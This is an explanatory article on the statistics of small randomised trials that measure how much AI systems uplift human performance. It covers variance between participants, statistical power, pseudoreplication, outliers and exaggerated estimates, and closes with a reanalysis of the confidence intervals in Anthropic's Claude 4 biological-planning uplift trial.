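# Differences Between Participants in Small Trials of AI Uplift

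## What is an uplift trial, and how much do its participants differ?

An uplift trial is an experiment that measures how much an artificial intelligence (AI) system changes what people can do. Researchers give some participants access to the system but not others, set everyone the same work and compare the results. The systems are mostly large language models, the technology behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT. The work may be programming, legal analysis, or an exercise that stands in for a step in the misuse of biology. Companies and governments increasingly use these trials to help judge whether a new model would help someone do serious harm, so a result can affect how, or whether, a company releases the model.

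Uplift is the change in human performance from access to an AI system, relative to a stated alternative such as the internet alone. The alternative has to be stated because people always have one. In *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed people who run these trials. One interviewee pointed out that programmers had autocomplete long before they had AI assistants, so an assistant's uplift over autocomplete is a different quantity from its uplift over a blank editor. Despite the name, uplift can be negative, and some trials find no improvement.

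The groups in a trial are called arms. People in the treatment arm have access to the AI, and people in the control arm have only the alternative. Researchers assign people to the arms at random. In the simplest setup, called a parallel design, each person works under only one condition.

### A trial with ten people per arm

Suppose that twenty people sit a test marked out of 100, ten with the internet alone and ten with the internet and an AI system. These scores are invented:

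- Internet alone: 12, 20, 25, 31, 36, 40, 44, 52, 63, 77
- With AI: 18, 29, 35, 44, 50, 54, 58, 66, 76, 90

The mean is 40 without AI and 52 with it. The difference is 12 points, and the uplift ratio, which is the mean with AI divided by the mean without it, is 1.3. The choice of measure matters because the same difference can correspond to different ratios. A rise from 10 to 22 is also 12 points, but its ratio is 2.2.

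The standard deviation (SD) is the typical distance of individual results from their mean. It is about 20 points in the control arm and 22 in the AI arm, so people within the same arm typically differ by more than the difference between the two arms' means.

The standard error (SE) is the typical distance between an estimate and its true value, which is what researchers would find if they could test an unlimited number of people of the same kind. An average over ten people varies less than one person's score, so the SE of the control mean is 6.3 points, less than a third of the SD. The SE of the difference between the arms is larger, at 9.3 points, because both means are uncertain.

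The SE gives a 95 percent confidence interval, a range computed by a method that would capture the true value in 95 percent of many repetitions of the trial. For these scores, the interval runs from about −8 to +32 points, so the data are compatible with an AI system that slightly lowers people's scores and with one that nearly doubles them. Because the interval includes zero, the result is not statistically significant by the usual convention.

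Power is the probability that a trial gives a statistically significant result when an effect of a stated size exists. If the true effect were 12 points and people varied as much as they do here, a trial with ten people per arm would have a power of about 23 percent, so more than three in four such trials would not give a significant result. To reach 80 percent, a common target, the researchers would need about 50 people per arm.

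### Where the spread comes from

Only part of an SD of 20 points comes from lasting differences between people. For example, someone with years of practice reading technical instructions will score well this week and next, with or without the AI. The between-person variance is the variance (the square of the SD) of people's underlying performance under the same condition.

People also differ in how much the AI changes their performance (effect variation). *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a reporting standard for tests of dangerous capabilities, includes examples from researchers who had run uplift trials. Some participants do not know that they can upload a photograph of their work to a chat assistant and ask what went wrong. Others rely on the assistant so heavily that they forget they are also allowed to search the internet. An interviewee at an AI company told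 Paskov and colleagues that a complete novice would probably show little uplift, but might succeed after six months of learning to use such tools.

One person's results also vary from task to task or attempt to attempt, and the within-person variance measures how much. A participant might score 70 on one task and 35 on another because the first resembled a job from last month, or because the second came after lunch.

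The last source of spread is grading error. If one grader gives an answer 55 and another gives the same answer 65, the scores differ by ten points even though no participant did anything differently. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to report how well human graders agree, but their standard covers tests of the model alone and offers only preliminary guidance on uplift trials.

When each person contributes a single score, that score combines these sources of variation, and they can't be separated afterwards. Only the AI arm contains effect variation, since nobody in the control arm has the AI. But with ten people per arm, an SD two points larger in the AI arm is not evidence of effect variation. Effect variation can even narrow the spread, if the AI helps weak participants most. Setting each person more tasks averages out much of the luck of the task and the grader, but it doesn't correct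 for an arm that happens to contain the stronger people.

### What random assignment guarantees

Random assignment protects a trial from bias. If researchers repeated the assignment many times with the same people, strong participants would land in the AI arm as often as in the control arm, and the average of the estimates would equal the true effect. Every other trait would balance out in the same way, including traits that nobody thought to measure.

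Random assignment does not guarantee equal groups in any one trial. If twenty people, five of whom are much stronger than the others, are split at random into two arms of ten, one arm will get at least four of the five about 30 percent of the time. The confidence interval already allows for this kind of chance imbalance, which is a large part of why it is so wide, but it can't be used to tell which arm was favored. The imbalance would usually be minor with hundreds of people per arm, but with ten, its size depends on how much people differ to begin with.

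### Programmers on the same task

Computer programming has the longest record of these measurements, including a famous figure that is wrong. Sackman, Erikson and Grant (1968), in *Exploratory Experimental Studies Comparing Online and Offline Programming Performance*, tested whether programmers find faults in their code faster when they work directly at a terminal ("online") or when they hand in jobs and wait two hours for the output ("offline"). In their main experiment, they randomly assigned twelve experienced programmers to two groups of six. Each programmer worked on one program online and a different one offline. One program evaluated algebraic expressions and the other found the path through a maze. They timed each programmer until the program handled a standard set of test inputs without error.

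Online work was faster on average, but the difference in raw hours was not statistically significant until Sackman and colleagues adjusted for each programmer's coding skill. Later readers noticed the range between individuals. On the algebra program, the slowest person needed 170 hours of debugging and the fastest needed 6, a ratio of 28:1.

The ratio became a staple of writing about programmers. Prechelt (1999), in *The 28:1 Grant/Sackman legend is misleading*, went back to the raw data and found that it mixes things that do not belong together. It pools the online and the offline group, so part of the gap is the effect of the working condition; within one condition the largest ratio is 14:1. Three of the twelve had also written in assembly language, which is much more laborious than the recommended high-level language, and two of those three were the slowest of all. Without them the ratio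 falls to 9.5:1. (Prechelt's text attaches the 28:1 to the maze program, but his own table and the original paper both have it under algebra.)

Prechelt's more fundamental objection is that the ratio of the slowest person's time to the fastest person's grows with the number of people, because a larger group is more likely to include somebody extraordinarily slow. He proposed comparing the typical member of the slower half with the typical member of the faster half, or the typical members of the slowest and fastest quarters. He then computed these ratios for a much larger collection of data, covering 61 experiments or parts of experiments in software engineering, with 614 people and 1,491 measured work times.

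| Comparison of work times | Algebra debugging, more variable group of six | Typical in Prechelt's collection |
|---|---|---|
| Slowest person to fastest | 14.2 | rarely above 10, except in programming tasks |
| Slowest quarter to fastest quarter | 5.8 | 2 to 3 |
| Slower half to faster half | 3.3 | about 2 |

Other data show similar differences. Prechelt cites a 1984 field study in which 166 professional developers from 35 organisations solved the same task, and the slower half took 1.9 times as long as the faster half. *Empirical Software Engineering Vignettes* (2022) analyses a later dataset of Prechelt's, in which the slowest person writing in Java took 63 hours and the fastest took 3.8. That is a factor of 17, but the 75th percentile was only about 2.5 times the 25th.

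The typical ratio of two to one is smaller than the legend claimed, but it is still a lot of variation for a small trial. The SD of work times in Prechelt's collection was typically about half the mean. With two arms of ten people, the difference between the arms then has an SE of about 22 percent of the mean. That is larger than the median effect of the methods these experiments compared, which was 14 percent after a correction for chance. The groups in the collection averaged about eleven people. Smaller groups tended to show larger effects, since chance differences between the groups were adding to the real ones. Even among experiments with at least twelve people per group, the average power was below 40 percent.

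These figures do not apply directly to AI trials. Most of the participants were computer science students, whose training is fairly uniform, and Prechelt suspected that working programmers vary more. The spread also depends on the task and on what researchers measure. Time is an imperfect measure, because in many of the experiments people could finish early by handing in worse work. Time varied much less when people reviewed code for defects than when they wrote programs, perhaps because reviewers can stop whenever they like, so they differ in the quality of their work instead.

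### Why trials of AI stay small

Researchers can reduce the effect of differences between participants by recruiting more of them, and some do. In a RAND Corporation study, Paskov and colleagues spoke in July and August 2025 with 16 practitioners who had run or were running uplift trials. They discussed 16 trials, 15 of them randomised with at least two arms. The trials had from under 20 to nearly 5,000 participants, with a median of 110, and only three had more than 1,000. Six of the 16 trials dealt with biology, and seven aimed at least partly to assess how much a model could help an attacker in a worst case.

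A trial of the median size, 110 people, has about 55 per arm if it has two equal arms, which is roughly what the invented example above would have needed. Half of the trials were smaller. The interviewees were also recruited informally, through publications, system cards and referrals, and only one worked at an AI company. The companies' own trials, which most directly inform release decisions, are therefore probably underrepresented in these figures.

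Money is the most obvious constraint. One interviewee wanted to study practising lawyers but settled for law students because lawyers' time cost too much. Tasks that matter for safety can be long, especially when they involve laboratory work, and each additional participant needs supervision, equipment and pay throughout. Some researchers also choose a smaller, more carefully selected group to reduce variation or to keep people from dropping out.

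Vetting shrinks the pool further. McCaslin and colleagues report from their interviews that practical constraints can lead an organisation to use its own employees or to admit only people with a security clearance. These participants may know far more about technology or the subject than the potential misusers they are supposed to represent, which would make the sample unrepresentative as well as small.

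Secrecy mainly limits what outsiders can learn after a trial is over. Three of the 16 trials were never expected to be published, for proprietary or security reasons, and published accounts often omit the method. One interviewee complained that readers of a developer's report may not learn whether participants had a day or a week, or whether they took a multiple-choice exam or planned something at length. Outsiders cannot combine the results of several small trials without knowing what each one measured.

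Taking longer to recruit more people also carries a risk, because the models change. A cybersecurity researcher described a model that began to refuse requests it had previously answered after an update. The model's name stayed the same, and the earlier version was no longer available. In a trial lasting three months, participants who start late may be using a different system from those who started early. Researchers also can't rerun the trial on a new model as they would an automated test. They have to recruit new people, who by then have had more practice with AI than the last group.

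## How can differences between people hide or imitate the effect of the AI?

The difference between the two arms' mean scores is partly the effect of the AI and partly whatever else made the people in one arm score higher. In a small trial, these other causes can cancel a real effect or look like one, and the means alone don't show which has happened.

### The parts of a score

Statisticians handle this by writing each score as a sum:

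score = average + effect of AI + person + person's own response to AI + task + error

Suppose a participant in the AI arm scores 71 on a task. The average score without AI, over all people and tasks, is 40, and the AI adds 12 points for a typical person. This participant knows the subject and would score 9 points above average with or without the AI. But she has little practice with chat assistants, so the AI adds 4 points less for her than for a typical person. The task is 6 points easier than average. The remaining 8 points are error, perhaps because the task suited her or the grader was generous.

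The researchers see only the 71. For someone in the control arm, both AI terms are zero.

The individual terms average to zero across a large population, so each matters only through its variance. The variance of the person term is the between-person variance, and the variance of people's individual responses to AI is the effect variation. The task and error terms together make up the within-person variance. When everyone does the same tasks, as the formulas below assume, an easy task raises average scores equally in both arms, so its difficulty doesn't affect the comparison. Differences in difficulty act as extra error if participants get different tasks.

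### More people or more tasks

Let σ² be the variance of a single score in the control arm, and let ρ be the share of that variance that comes from lasting differences between people. This share is called the intraclass correlation because it is also the correlation between two scores of the same person. If ρ is 0.5, half of the variance comes from these differences and half from luck on the day.

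Take n people per arm who do k tasks each. Luck averages out over a person's tasks and ability does not, so the variance of one person's average is

ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/k

Baker, Vilidaite and colleagues (2019), in *Power contours*, use an equivalent expression to plan psychology experiments. Averaging over n people divides it by n. The arms contain different people, so the variances of their two means add up, and the variance of the difference between the arms is

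2σ²/n × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/k)

The SE of the difference is the square root of this. The number of people divides the whole expression, whereas the number of tasks divides only the part that comes from luck. However many tasks people do, the variance can't fall below 2σ²ρ/n, which is the variation from who happened to land in which arm. Here is the SE of the difference, in points, with ten people per arm and an SD of 20:

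| Tasks per person | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.9 | 8.9 | 8.9 |
| 2 | 6.9 | 7.7 | 8.5 |
| 4 | 5.7 | 7.1 | 8.2 |
| 8 | 4.9 | 6.7 | 8.1 |
| No limit | 4.0 | 6.3 | 8.0 |

If ρ, the correlation between one person's scores on different tasks, is 0.5, going from one task per person to eight cuts the standard error by a quarter. Adding more tasks beyond that would cut it by at most another 0.4 points. Doubling the number of people from 10 to 20 per arm, with eight tasks each, reduces it to 4.7 points.

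Real data follow this pattern fairly closely. *Two to five repeated measurements per patient reduced the required sample size* used results from a trial of patients with rheumatic diseases to work out how many patients it would have needed with more measurements of each. Three measurements per patient cut the required number by 21 percent on average, and five cut it by only 27 percent. A ρ of two thirds in the formula gives 22 and 27 percent. (For two of the outcomes, the fourth and fifth measurements made things slightly worse, which the simple formula doesn't allow for.)

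Giving each person more tasks helps much more when ρ is low. Baker and colleagues reanalysed eight datasets from psychology and neuroscience, and in every one the within-person variance was larger than the between-person variance. In a gambling task, raising the number of choices per person from 5 to 40 cut the number of people needed from 400 to 200. But choosing between decks of cards is quick, and tasks in uplift trials can be much longer. In the trial reported in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), participants had up to 13 hours for the most involved tasks, and the 47 people with technical backgrounds typically did one task each. When each person does only one task, researchers can't average out any of that person's luck, whatever ρ is.

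If the AI's effect varies between people with variance σ_r², and this variation is unrelated to their ability, it also adds σ_r²/n to the variance of the estimated difference between arms, where n is the number of people per arm. This term appears only once because only the AI arm is affected, and extra tasks don't reduce it. With ten people per arm and eight tasks, an SD of 10 points in people's response to the AI raises the SE from 6.7 to 7.4 points. If the AI helps weak participants most, the SE can fall instead.

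Having few tasks limits what a trial can show, however many people take part. An AI system may help a lot with one task and hardly at all with another, so the result of a trial with only three tasks depends on which three the researchers picked. *Assessing effect sizes, variability, and power* (2024) calculated power for online experiments on how people produce words. For one effect, 45 participants were enough for 80 percent power with 90 items, but with 20 items, power stayed below 60 percent even with 96 participants. This limit applies only when researchers want to draw conclusions about tasks of that kind in general, rather than just the tasks they set.

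### Eighty answers from ten people

Ten people who do eight tasks each produce 80 scores. Entering these into a standard test as 80 observations would give a wrong result, because the test assumes that the scores are independent. Two scores from the same strong participant are not independent, since that person's skill raises both.

The correction follows from the variance formula. The n × k scores are worth

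nk / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ten people, eight tasks and a ρ of 0.5, this is 80/4.5, or about 18. In other words, the arm's mean is about as precise as if 18 people had done one task each. As k grows the value approaches n/ρ, so ten people with a ρ of 0.5 are never worth more than 20 independent scores. Sikkel, Francis and colleagues (2017), in *Hierarchical statistical techniques are necessary to draw reliable conclusions*, work the case of ten subjects with 20 measurements each and get about 19.

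Treating the scores as independent makes the SE too small. With an SD of 20 points and 80 scores per arm, the SE of the difference would come out at 3.2 points instead of 6.7. If the AI had no effect, the trial would then report a significant difference about 36 percent of the time instead of the intended 5 percent, because differences between people would be mistaken for an effect of the AI.

Biologists call this error pseudoreplication, and *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies* gives an extreme example. Researchers measure two rats ten times each and test whether they come from a population with a mean of 50. Treating the 20 measurements as independent gives a 95 percent confidence interval from 32.9 to 40.2 and a p-value (the probability of a result at least this extreme if the mean were 50) of 0.00000027. Correctly counting each rat as one observation gives an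 interval from −46 to 119 and a p-value of 0.287.

Even a small correlation between cells from the same animal can change a conclusion. Sikkel and colleagues compared 79 heart cells from ten rats with heart failure and 76 cells from ten healthy rats. For one measure of timing, ρ was only 0.12, but the p-value rose from 0.018, which is significant, to 0.109 once they accounted for which rat each cell came from. Each rat supplied about eight cells, so the small correlation applied to many pairs of cells.

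The simplest safe analysis is to average each person's scores and compare the ten averages in one group with the ten in the other. A mixed model, which is a regression that estimates the treatment effect together with the variances between people and between tasks, serves the same purpose and works better when people complete different numbers of tasks. Zhang and colleagues fitted such models, with terms for each participant and each question, when they compared how people wrote their answers with and without AI. This suited their data, because ten of their 57 participants each did many tasks over two months. Estimating ρ from such data is a separate problem, and with ten people the estimate is rough.

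### What a small trial can detect

The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true effect that a trial would detect with a given power, here 80 percent. For a large trial it is about 2.8 times the SE of the difference. An estimate must be about two SEs from zero to be significant, and the remaining 0.8 is a margin that makes a true effect of this size give a significant estimate four times out of five. The multiple is slightly larger for small trials because they estimate the SD from few people.

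The table gives the effect in standard deviations of a single score, for a parallel design and a two-sided test at the 5 percent level. The last column assumes eight tasks per person and a ρ of 0.5.

| People per arm | One task each | In points, if the SD is 20 | Eight tasks each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.0 | 40 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 1.3 | 26 | 1.0 |
| 20 | 0.9 | 18 | 0.7 |
| 50 | 0.57 | 11 | 0.42 |
| 75 | 0.46 | 9 | 0.35 |

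An effect of 1.3 SD is very large. It would lift an average participant above about 90 percent of the control arm, and an effect of 2 SD would lift her above 98 percent. Zhang and colleagues mention that earlier uplift studies had as few as 8 to 10 participants, or four to five per arm if split equally between two arms.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of 33 recommendations drawn from fields with longer experience of such trials, suggests planning for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 SD when no better information is available. Detecting an effect of that size with one score per person takes about 100 to 175 people per arm. The guidelines also recommend a stricter significance level of 0.5 percent, which raises the number to between 170 and 300 per arm. The median trial in Paskov and colleagues' interviews had 110 people in total. The planning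 figure is a deliberately cautious assumption, and some measured effects are much larger.

Averaging over tasks shrinks the SD, so the same effect looks larger when it is quoted in SDs. *How Many Participants Do We Have to Include in Properly Powered Experiments?* reports this difference for a group of replicated psychology experiments in which each person worked under both conditions. The average effect was 0.76 SD when calculated from people's averages and 0.24 SD from a single observation per condition. Anyone who plans a trial around a published effect needs to know which SD it refers to.

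### When one arm gets the stronger people

Random assignment can leave the two arms of a small trial with unequal average ability. With ten people per arm, each arm's average has an SE of 0.32 between-person SDs, and the gap between the two averages has an SE of 0.45. A gap of half an SD is only 1.1 times that SE, so in about a quarter of such trials the arms will differ in average ability by more than half an SD before anyone uses the AI. This happens in 43 percent of trials with five people per arm, 11 percent with 20, and about 1 percent with 50.

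In the running example, with a ρ of 0.5, the between-person SD is 14 points. Suppose the AI really adds 12 points. If the control arm is stronger by 7 points, half the between-person SD, the trial shows an effect of 5, and the researchers may conclude that the AI hardly matters. If the AI arm is stronger by 7, the trial shows an effect of 19, which is close to significant even with one task per person. In each direction, a gap of 7 points or more occurs in about one trial in eight.

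The same thing happens with yes-or-no traits. *Randomization Does Not Help Much, Comparability Does* shows that if a share p of people have a trait and each of two arms has n people, the difference between the arms in the number of people with the trait has a variance of 2np(1 − p). If half of all possible recruits use a chat assistant every day, one arm will have at least three more daily users than the other in about a quarter of trials with ten people per arm. Chu, Walter and colleagues (2012) studied such chance imbalances using simulated trials in *Assessment and Implication of Prognostic Imbalance in Randomized Controlled Trials*, and point out that they can push an estimate in either direction, particularly when the trial is small.

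Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) warn in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, a later account of the same interviews, that an uneven spread of skill with AI between the arms can obscure what the AI itself contributes. In the model, this skill belongs mostly to the person's own response to AI, which is present only in the AI arm. Ten unusually good prompters would therefore raise the estimate if they were in the AI arm but change it little if they were in the control arm. A test of subject knowledge before the trial would not reveal this difference. Some of the trials described to McCaslin and colleagues train everyone to use AI tools at the start to reduce the variation.

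Many researchers check for imbalance by running a significance test on the participants' characteristics in the two arms. CONSORT, the reporting standard for medical trials, advises against this, as *In medical research, what appears to be intuitive and sensible* explains. If the assignment was random, any difference is already known to be due to chance, which is what the test is meant to assess. In a small trial, the test can also miss an imbalance large enough to change the result. With ten people in each arm, a gap of half an SD has a p-value of about 0.28, so the researchers would report no significant imbalance.

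It is better to measure the important traits beforehand and use them to balance the assignment or adjust the analysis. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends measuring AI skill and subject expertise first, then randomising within groups of similar people in any trial with fewer than 500 participants.

### When one person decides the result

In an arm of n people, one person who scores x points above the average of the rest raises the arm's mean by x/n. On a test marked out of 100, this shift can't exceed 100/n points. Work times have no upper limit, so one very slow person can shift the mean time by any amount.

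Suppose an AI assistant cuts a programming job from ten hours to seven, times have an SD of three hours, and a trial with ten people per arm matches these averages exactly. The difference is statistically significant. If one AI user who took seven hours were replaced by someone who took 63, like the slowest Java programmer in Prechelt's data, the mean of the AI arm would rise to 12.6 hours, and the AI would appear to slow people down by a quarter. If the same person were in the control arm of a trial of a useless assistant, the assistant would appear to save a third of the time.

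But the second result would not be significant, because an extreme value also inflates the SD. Suppose there are n people per arm and everyone has the same score except one person, whose score differs by x. That person shifts the difference between the arms by x/n, but the SE is also x/n, so the difference is exactly one SE from zero, however large x is. With ten per arm, it would take four such people in the same arm to reach significance. A single outlier can therefore badly distort the estimate or hide a real effect, but it can't produce a significant effect by itself.

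Researchers can check whether one person drives the result by repeating the analysis once for each participant, leaving that person out. If each person did several tasks, they have to leave out all of that person's answers at once. In the invented trial with means of 40 and 52, the full estimate is 12 points. It falls to 7.8 without the best AI user, who scored 90, and rises to 16.1 without the best person in the control arm, who scored 77. The other 18 estimates lie in between, and none of the 20 is statistically significant. So leaving out one person can change the estimate by about a third, but the trial is inconclusive whoever is left out. The method can miss two outliers in the same arm, because when one is removed, the other still affects the estimate.

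A result that depends on one person may still be right, and researchers shouldn't simply exclude that person. Someone who took 63 hours may have misread the instructions, or may represent real users who get stuck. In a safety trial, an unusually capable participant may matter most. Under the guidelines, researchers may exclude people only by rules they registered in advance, and should report results with and without those people. The guidelines also include checks for outliers and influential observations among those that every trial should report. For work times, analysing the logarithm is often better than excluding anyone, because it turns ratios into differences and so reduces the influence of very slow participants.

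### Significant results that are too large

An underpowered trial usually misses a real effect. When its estimate is statistically significant, it is usually too large and occasionally has the wrong sign. In *Beyond Power Calculations*, Gelman and Carlin (2014) call a significant estimate with the wrong sign a Type S error and an exaggerated one a Type M (magnitude) error. They measure Type M error with the exaggeration ratio, which is the average size of the significant estimates divided by the true effect.

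If the true effect is 0.5 SD and each arm has ten people with one score each, the SE of the difference is 0.45 SD. The true effect is then only 1.1 SEs from zero, and the power is a little under 20 percent. An estimate has to reach about 2.1 SEs, or 0.94 SD, to be significant, so a trial that correctly measured the effect as 0.5 SD would have a non-significant result. Nearly all significant estimates are almost twice the true effect or more, and on average they are more than twice as large. They are too large because the stronger or luckier people were in the AI arm.

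In this example, at most about one in a hundred significant results has the wrong sign. Wrong signs become common when the effect is smaller. With a true effect of 0.2 SD and the same ten people per arm, power is 7 percent, and about one in nine significant results would show the AI making people worse. Gelman and Carlin find that, in general, exaggeration becomes a problem when power is below 50 percent, and wrong signs become a problem when it is below 10 percent. At 80 percent power, the exaggeration ratio is only 1.12.

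To use these calculations, researchers need a plausible value for the true effect from outside the trial. One of Gelman and Carlin's examples is a psychology paper that reported a difference of 17 percentage points in voting preferences between women at different stages of the menstrual cycle, with an SE of 8.1. Polls suggest that so few people change their minds during a campaign that even 2 points would be a large difference. If the true difference was 2 points, the study had a power of 6 percent, a 24 percent chance that a significant result would have the wrong sign, and an exaggeration ratio of 9.7. If the researchers had used their own estimate of 17 points in the calculation, the study would have looked reasonable.

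This is harder for uplift trials, since there is little earlier evidence and each new model may be better than the last. Gelman and Carlin recommend trying a range of effect sizes in such cases. A significant result from a small trial then counts as strong evidence only for someone who already thinks large effects are plausible.

*Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* argues that these calculations help neither to design a study nor to interpret one, and that researchers should instead test whether an effect exceeds some minimum size that matters. Lakens (2025), in *Type S and M errors as rhetorical tool*, points out that Gelman doesn't use them, although the original paper strongly recommended them. Gelman (2016), in *More on my paper with John Carlin*, had already admitted this, explaining that he doesn't want to summarise results by statistical significance.

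Selecting only the significant results exaggerates the AI's effect, whereas the estimates from all trials, significant or not, are right on average. If researchers publish every estimate with its confidence interval, readers can combine them without this bias. Later analysis cannot fully correct the bias if a company or journal releases only the significant estimates.

### When a small trial is enough

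Gelman and Carlin define "small" relative to the true effect and to how much the estimate varies, so ten people per arm can be enough. A trial of that size has 80 percent power to detect an effect of 1.3 SD. If the AI raised typical scores from 40 to 80 with an SD of 20, the effect would be 2 SD, the power would be about 99 percent, and a significant estimate would hardly be exaggerated.

A small trial can detect an effect more easily if the effect is larger or participants' results vary less. Results vary less when participants resemble each other, but then the findings apply to fewer people. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that exploratory research into how different people use AI needs a varied group, although a highly varied group needs a much larger sample than may be feasible. Comparing each person's own results across conditions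 also removes lasting differences in ability, which account for a large part of the variation. In one of Baker and colleagues' datasets, on how quickly people respond to a visual cue, eight people were enough for 80 percent power because each did more than 50 trials per condition and the effect was 1.2 SD.

Some uplift trials have found effects large enough to detect with few participants. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, access to AI raised accuracy from about 5 percent to over 17 percent across 57 participants. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is the odds ratio, and the uplift ratio is about 3.4. The confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 2.63 to 6.87, and even the lower end is a substantial improvement. An interval like this can establish that there is uplift while leaving its size uncertain by a factor of more than two.

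*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) reports an even smaller trial. Five people tried to reproduce the computations behind 20 published papers, with and without the help of AI agents, and the estimated benefit was statistically significant. The paper notes that five people and 20 papers were too few to investigate whether the agents helped some people, or some fields, more than others. The five also co-wrote the paper, so they knew what the trial was meant to find. A researcher from another field might benefit much less, and testing the same five people on more papers would not have shown this.

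## What can about ten people per arm say about a safety threshold?

A company that tests a model for dangerous capabilities usually wants to know both whether the AI helps people and whether it helps enough to require stronger safeguards. A trial with ten people per arm can answer the first question without answering the second, as in the trials by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Few other companies have published anything comparable. *Human uplift trials* (2025), the Future of Life Institute's comparison of seven developers, lists Anthropic as the only one with a human uplift trial.

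### The planning trial

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), the safety report that accompanied Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, describes a trial with groups of 8 to 10 outside contractors. They had up to two days to write a plan for how a hypothetical adversary might acquire a biological weapon. The control arm had only basic internet resources, and the other arms also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans with a detailed rubric.

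| Arm | Average score | Uplift ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | |
| With Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 |
| With Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 |

Anthropic compared the ratios with two fixed thresholds. A ratio of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable, and a ratio of 5 or more would mean significant additional risk. Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 4 did not meet the bar for stronger safeguards, but that Opus 4 was close enough that the company was "unable to rule out" the need for them. It released Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard and Sonnet 4 under the less strict ASL-2.

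Opus 4 almost certainly raised scores in the trial. The 38-point difference is at least four SEs from zero on any plausible reading of the ± signs. It amounts to two or three SDs, well above the 1.3 SDs that a trial with ten people per arm can reliably detect. It is much harder to tell whether the true ratio is below 2.8.

### How uncertain is a ratio of 2.53?

The answer depends on what "± 13%" means, which Anthropic doesn't define in the text or the chart's caption. It could be the standard deviation of individual scores, the standard error of the mean, or half the width of a 95 percent confidence interval.

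Suppose first that it is the SD, and that each arm had nine people. The SE of each mean is then 13/√9, or 4.3 points. The same 4.3 points are 17 percent of the control mean but only 7 percent of the Opus 4 mean. For a ratio, these relative errors are what count, and a standard approximation combines them on the logarithmic scale:

SE of log ratio ≈ √[(SE of AI mean / AI mean)² + (SE of control mean / control mean)²]

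This gives a standard error of 0.19. With so few people, a 95 percent interval extends about 2.1 standard errors in each direction, which on the original scale means dividing and multiplying the ratio by about 1.5. The published means give a ratio of 2.52 (Anthropic presumably calculated its 2.53 before rounding), so the interval runs from 1.7 to 3.7.

The approximation works less well when the control mean is uncertain. Fieller's method avoids this problem by testing one candidate ratio at a time. If the true ratio is 2.8, then the AI mean minus 2.8 times the control mean should be zero, apart from chance. Here the difference is 63 − 70, or −7 points. Its SE is √[4.3² + (2.8 × 4.3)²], or 12.9 points, because multiplying the control mean by 2.8 multiplies its error too. The difference is only about half an SE from zero, so the data are compatible with a ratio of 2.8. For a candidate of 5,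 the difference is −62 points with an SE of 22, which is 2.8 SEs from zero, so the test excludes 5. The interval consists of all the ratios that the test does not exclude.

| If "± 13" is | Implied SD of individual scores | 95% interval, log approximation | 95% interval, Fieller |
|---|---|---|---|
| the SD | 13 | 1.7 to 3.7 | 1.8 to 4.1 |
| half of a 95% interval | 17 to 20 | 1.4 to 4.4 | 1.6 to 5.4 |
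| the SE | 39 | 0.8 to 8 | 1.0 upwards, no limit |

The last row has no upper limit because the control mean would be less than two standard errors from zero. The true control mean could then be close to zero, so the data couldn't rule out arbitrarily large ratios.

That reading is implausible anyway. Scores between 0 and 100 with a mean of 25 can't have an SD much above 43, and an SD near 43 would require about a quarter of the people to score close to 100 and everyone else to score close to 0. Anthropic reports that every participant's plan contained critical failures, so it is unlikely that the control group produced several near-perfect plans.

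Choosing between the first two rows is harder. Elsewhere in the same card, Anthropic gives ± figures for the rates at which its models respond harmlessly and calls them a margin of error, which is slight evidence for the second row. The interval includes 2.8 in both rows. In the second row, Fieller's interval also includes 5, so the trial alone wouldn't rule out even the upper line.

Adding people would narrow the interval only slowly. For an interval around 2.52 to end below 2.8, each arm would need about 110 people if the SD is 13 and about 250 if it is 20. This comparison is unusually demanding because the two values are so close together.

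### One control arm, two ratios

The control arm contributes 86 percent of the variance of the log ratio for Opus 4. This is because the control mean is small, and an error of a few points is a large fraction of a small mean.

If the control mean had been 22.5 instead of 25, the ratio would have been exactly 2.8. That could have happened if just one of the nine control participants had scored 22.5 points lower. With the control mean still at 25, the Opus 4 mean would have had to rise from 63 to 70 to reach the same ratio, which takes 63 more points across nine people. One person could add that many only by writing a nearly perfect plan instead of a poor one.

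Both models' ratios also have the same control mean as their denominator. If the nine people in the control arm happened to be weak planners, both ratios are too high, and if they were unusually good, both are too low. The table shows what the ratios would be for other control means, all of them within about one SE of 25 or slightly more:

| Control mean | Opus 4 ratio | Sonnet 4 ratio |
|---|---|---|
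| 20 | 3.2 | 2.1 |
| 22.5 | 2.8 | 1.9 |
| 25 (observed) | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| 30 | 2.1 | 1.4 |

Both ratios fall below 2.8, but they share one small control group, so the errors of their logs have a correlation of about 0.8. The two results are therefore not independent evidence of how much uplift Claude 4 models give.

The two models can be compared directly, without the control arm. The Opus 4 group scored 21 points higher than the Sonnet 4 group, a difference of 3.7 SEs if ± means the SD and 2.4 if it means half the width of a confidence interval. That is reasonably good evidence that people did better with Opus 4. However, Anthropic notes that the trial used an earlier version of Sonnet 4, which was probably less capable than the released version.

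Since the control arm matters so much, it should be the largest. Assigning 15 of the same 27 people to the control arm and six to each model would have reduced the SE of the log ratio for Opus 4 by about 15 percent.

### Where the lines came from

The lines at 2.8 and 5 first appear in the system card of an earlier model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic explains there that they come from an analysis of how much uplift in a "real-world" trial would be dangerous. It considers a written plan a much weaker proxy, because a plan leaves out practical skill, access to materials and persistence, but it applied similar lines to the written trials anyway to be conservative. However, people who score 2.8 times as high on a rubric are not necessarily 2.8 times as likely to succeed, and their chance of success could in principle rise by more than their score.

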